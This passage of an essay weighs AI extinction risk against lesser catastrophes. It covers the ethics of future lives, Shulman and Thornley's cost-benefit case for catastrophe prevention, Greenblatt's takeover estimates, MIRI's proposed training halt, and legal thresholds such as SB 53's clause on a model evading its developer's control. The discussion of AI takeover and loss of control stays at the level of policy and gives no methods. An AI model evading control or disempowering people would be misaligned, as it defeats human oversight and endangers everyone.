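Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives belong to people who may never exist. Some philosophers deny that it would be a loss if they never existed, because nobody would be there to suffer it. Parfit (2017) considers the principle that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. That principle would permit everyone to choose to have no children and so end human history, and Parfit thinks it is deeply mistaken.

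On this view, an AI that killed everyone would still do a terrible wrong, because it would kill eight billion people who wanted to live. But the difference between Parfit's two wars would shrink to roughly the 80 million extra deaths. People who reject Bostrom's arithmetic can still think extinction is bad in a special way, because it would end every culture and leave every shared project unfinished.

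People are more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad when they are asked to think about the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

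### Counting the people alive now

Shulman and Thornley think governments cannot base policy on the claim that losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. That claim would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and a democratic government that demanded them would lose its voters' support. Shulman and Thornley instead rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules.

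In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million Americans.

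American agencies put a money value on such savings by studying how much people will pay, or how much extra pay they demand, for small changes in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life saved, which makes the package worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7 percent a year, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade:

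$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

Americans alive today would gain about 80 percent of the years of life saved, so the package is worth about $517 billion to them, more than it costs. Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3 percent and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

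The weakest input is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, the package would not pay for itself for Americans alive today if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

They also treat all of Ord's 10 percent existential risk from AI as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths, although his definition includes futures in which people survive under a permanent dystopia. This inflates their estimate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within a decade. It affects their conclusion less, because that depends on how many deaths the measures would prevent.

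People can support this package without believing that AI could kill everyone. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of it. By the same cautious method, that research would be worth its cost to Americans alive today if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 50,000. This supports work on giving AI systems the aims their developers intend, on understanding how the systems reach decisions, and on rules for developing them. The package also includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

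This method does not support measures that cost too much or do too little for people now alive. On the cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could share the cost. Refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation also fail the test, because they would save very few of today's people. A refuge that held 10,000 people and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving them would save ten lives in expectation, worth $118 million at the department's main figure. Shulman and Thornley would still fund refuges as far as citizens were willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion annually.

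Shulman and Thornley claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight. One reason is that each safety measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, safer research halves the chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and better detection halves the chance that a spreading disease becomes an existential catastrophe. If each chance starts at 10 percent, the total risk is 1 percent. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point. Their claim is plausible for measures that each help a little. It would fail for AI if only a very expensive measure, such as stopping development for decades, could prevent a takeover.

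### Which decisions depend on extinction?

Greenblatt estimated that a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says that people probably shouldn't change their actions much if they come to think the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 percent instead of 90, or the reverse. Even if people survived, they would be disempowered and the future would probably be much less good.

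This is right for anyone who cares mainly about who controls the future. It is less convincing for someone who cares mainly about people now alive, since a takeover that left nearly everyone alive and comfortable would harm them far less than one that killed them all. Such a person might still support the same safety research, because it costs little compared with the harm from either outcome.

Vermeer, who led the RAND study, reaches a similar conclusion from a more sceptical position. He argues in Scientific American that investing in AI safety makes sense even for people who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because the same precautions reduce lesser harms that are more likely. He also recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, which would protect people from disasters whether or not AI is involved.

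The two men don't agree on every policy. Vermeer rejects shutting AI development down, and says this would make sense only if people did not care much about its benefits. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that might last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky and Soares lead.

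Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that number. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and inspectors would monitor any site with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some benefits of AI and that the agreement could make authoritarian abuses possible.

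Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive wars, biological attacks and economic upheaval caused by AI. They argue for a halt mainly because AI might permanently disempower people, which they say would plausibly lead to extinction. Permanent disempowerment would be enough for their argument even if some people survived. They add that others might support a halt because of unemployment, misuse or instability. But they also call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and cite surveys of experts in support, although the best-known survey question covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

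For people who count only those now alive, the number of deaths could decide whether such a halt is justified. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths (an invented figure), a 20-year halt would lead to 120 million more deaths. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, the halt would have to lower the chance of a takeover by more than 1.5 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. If a takeover would kill a quarter of them, the reduction would have to exceed 6 points. Someone who expected a reduction of 3 points would support the halt in the first case and oppose it in the second. Vermeer's objection is therefore too strong, because a person could care deeply about AI's benefits and still think they were not worth the risk.

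Whether to spend money on refuges depends even more on the kind of disaster. A refuge could let some people survive an AI-assisted pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, but it would probably not protect them from an AI that controlled the world and kept searching for survivors. Someone who expects extinction to come only after a takeover therefore has little reason to build refuges, however likely they think extinction is.

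### What laws and companies regulate

Legislators and AI companies have mostly avoided the dispute about extinction by setting thresholds far below it.

| Law or framework | Harm that it covers |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
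| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | "Systemic" risks to health, safety, rights or society, with no minimum number of deaths |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version of April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

California's threshold for a "catastrophic risk" is 50 people, or one in every 160 million people worldwide. A disaster that barely met Shulman and Thornley's definition of a global catastrophe would kill 100 million times as many. New York later amended its act to bring it closer to California's law. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used almost the same scale of harm as OpenAI's framework.

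SB 53 covers only certain causes of harm, including a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and must report serious incidents. The companies' own frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, so that stronger safeguards apply before it has harmed anyone.

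The European code comes closest to addressing the concern about takeover. It requires developers to assess four risks, including loss of control, which covers cases where people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if no one dies.

These rules could help prevent extinction by making early failures less likely or easier to notice. They don't require legislators to decide whether a failure could grow until it killed everyone. But they don't prohibit developing superintelligence, so someone who thinks any company that builds it will probably lose control of it has reason to want much stricter rules.

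### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics object that attention to extinction takes time and resources away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* added that talk of doom encourages countries to race for powerful AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has questioned the motives of people who invest heavily in AI while warning that it could end humanity.

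Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument and find it largely unsupported. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think the success of ChatGPT explains the growth better than warnings of extinction do. They also find that politicians kept addressing present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, while President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, held steady or grew.

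Newsom signed SB 53 about a year after that veto, so his record no longer shows that he puts present harms first. But California adopted laws addressing both present harms and catastrophic risk, which still supports the view that work on one need not displace work on the other. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

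Laws and search figures also cannot show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. The experiments measured what the public thought after reading a few headlines. Lawmakers and research funders, who have limited time and money, might respond differently.
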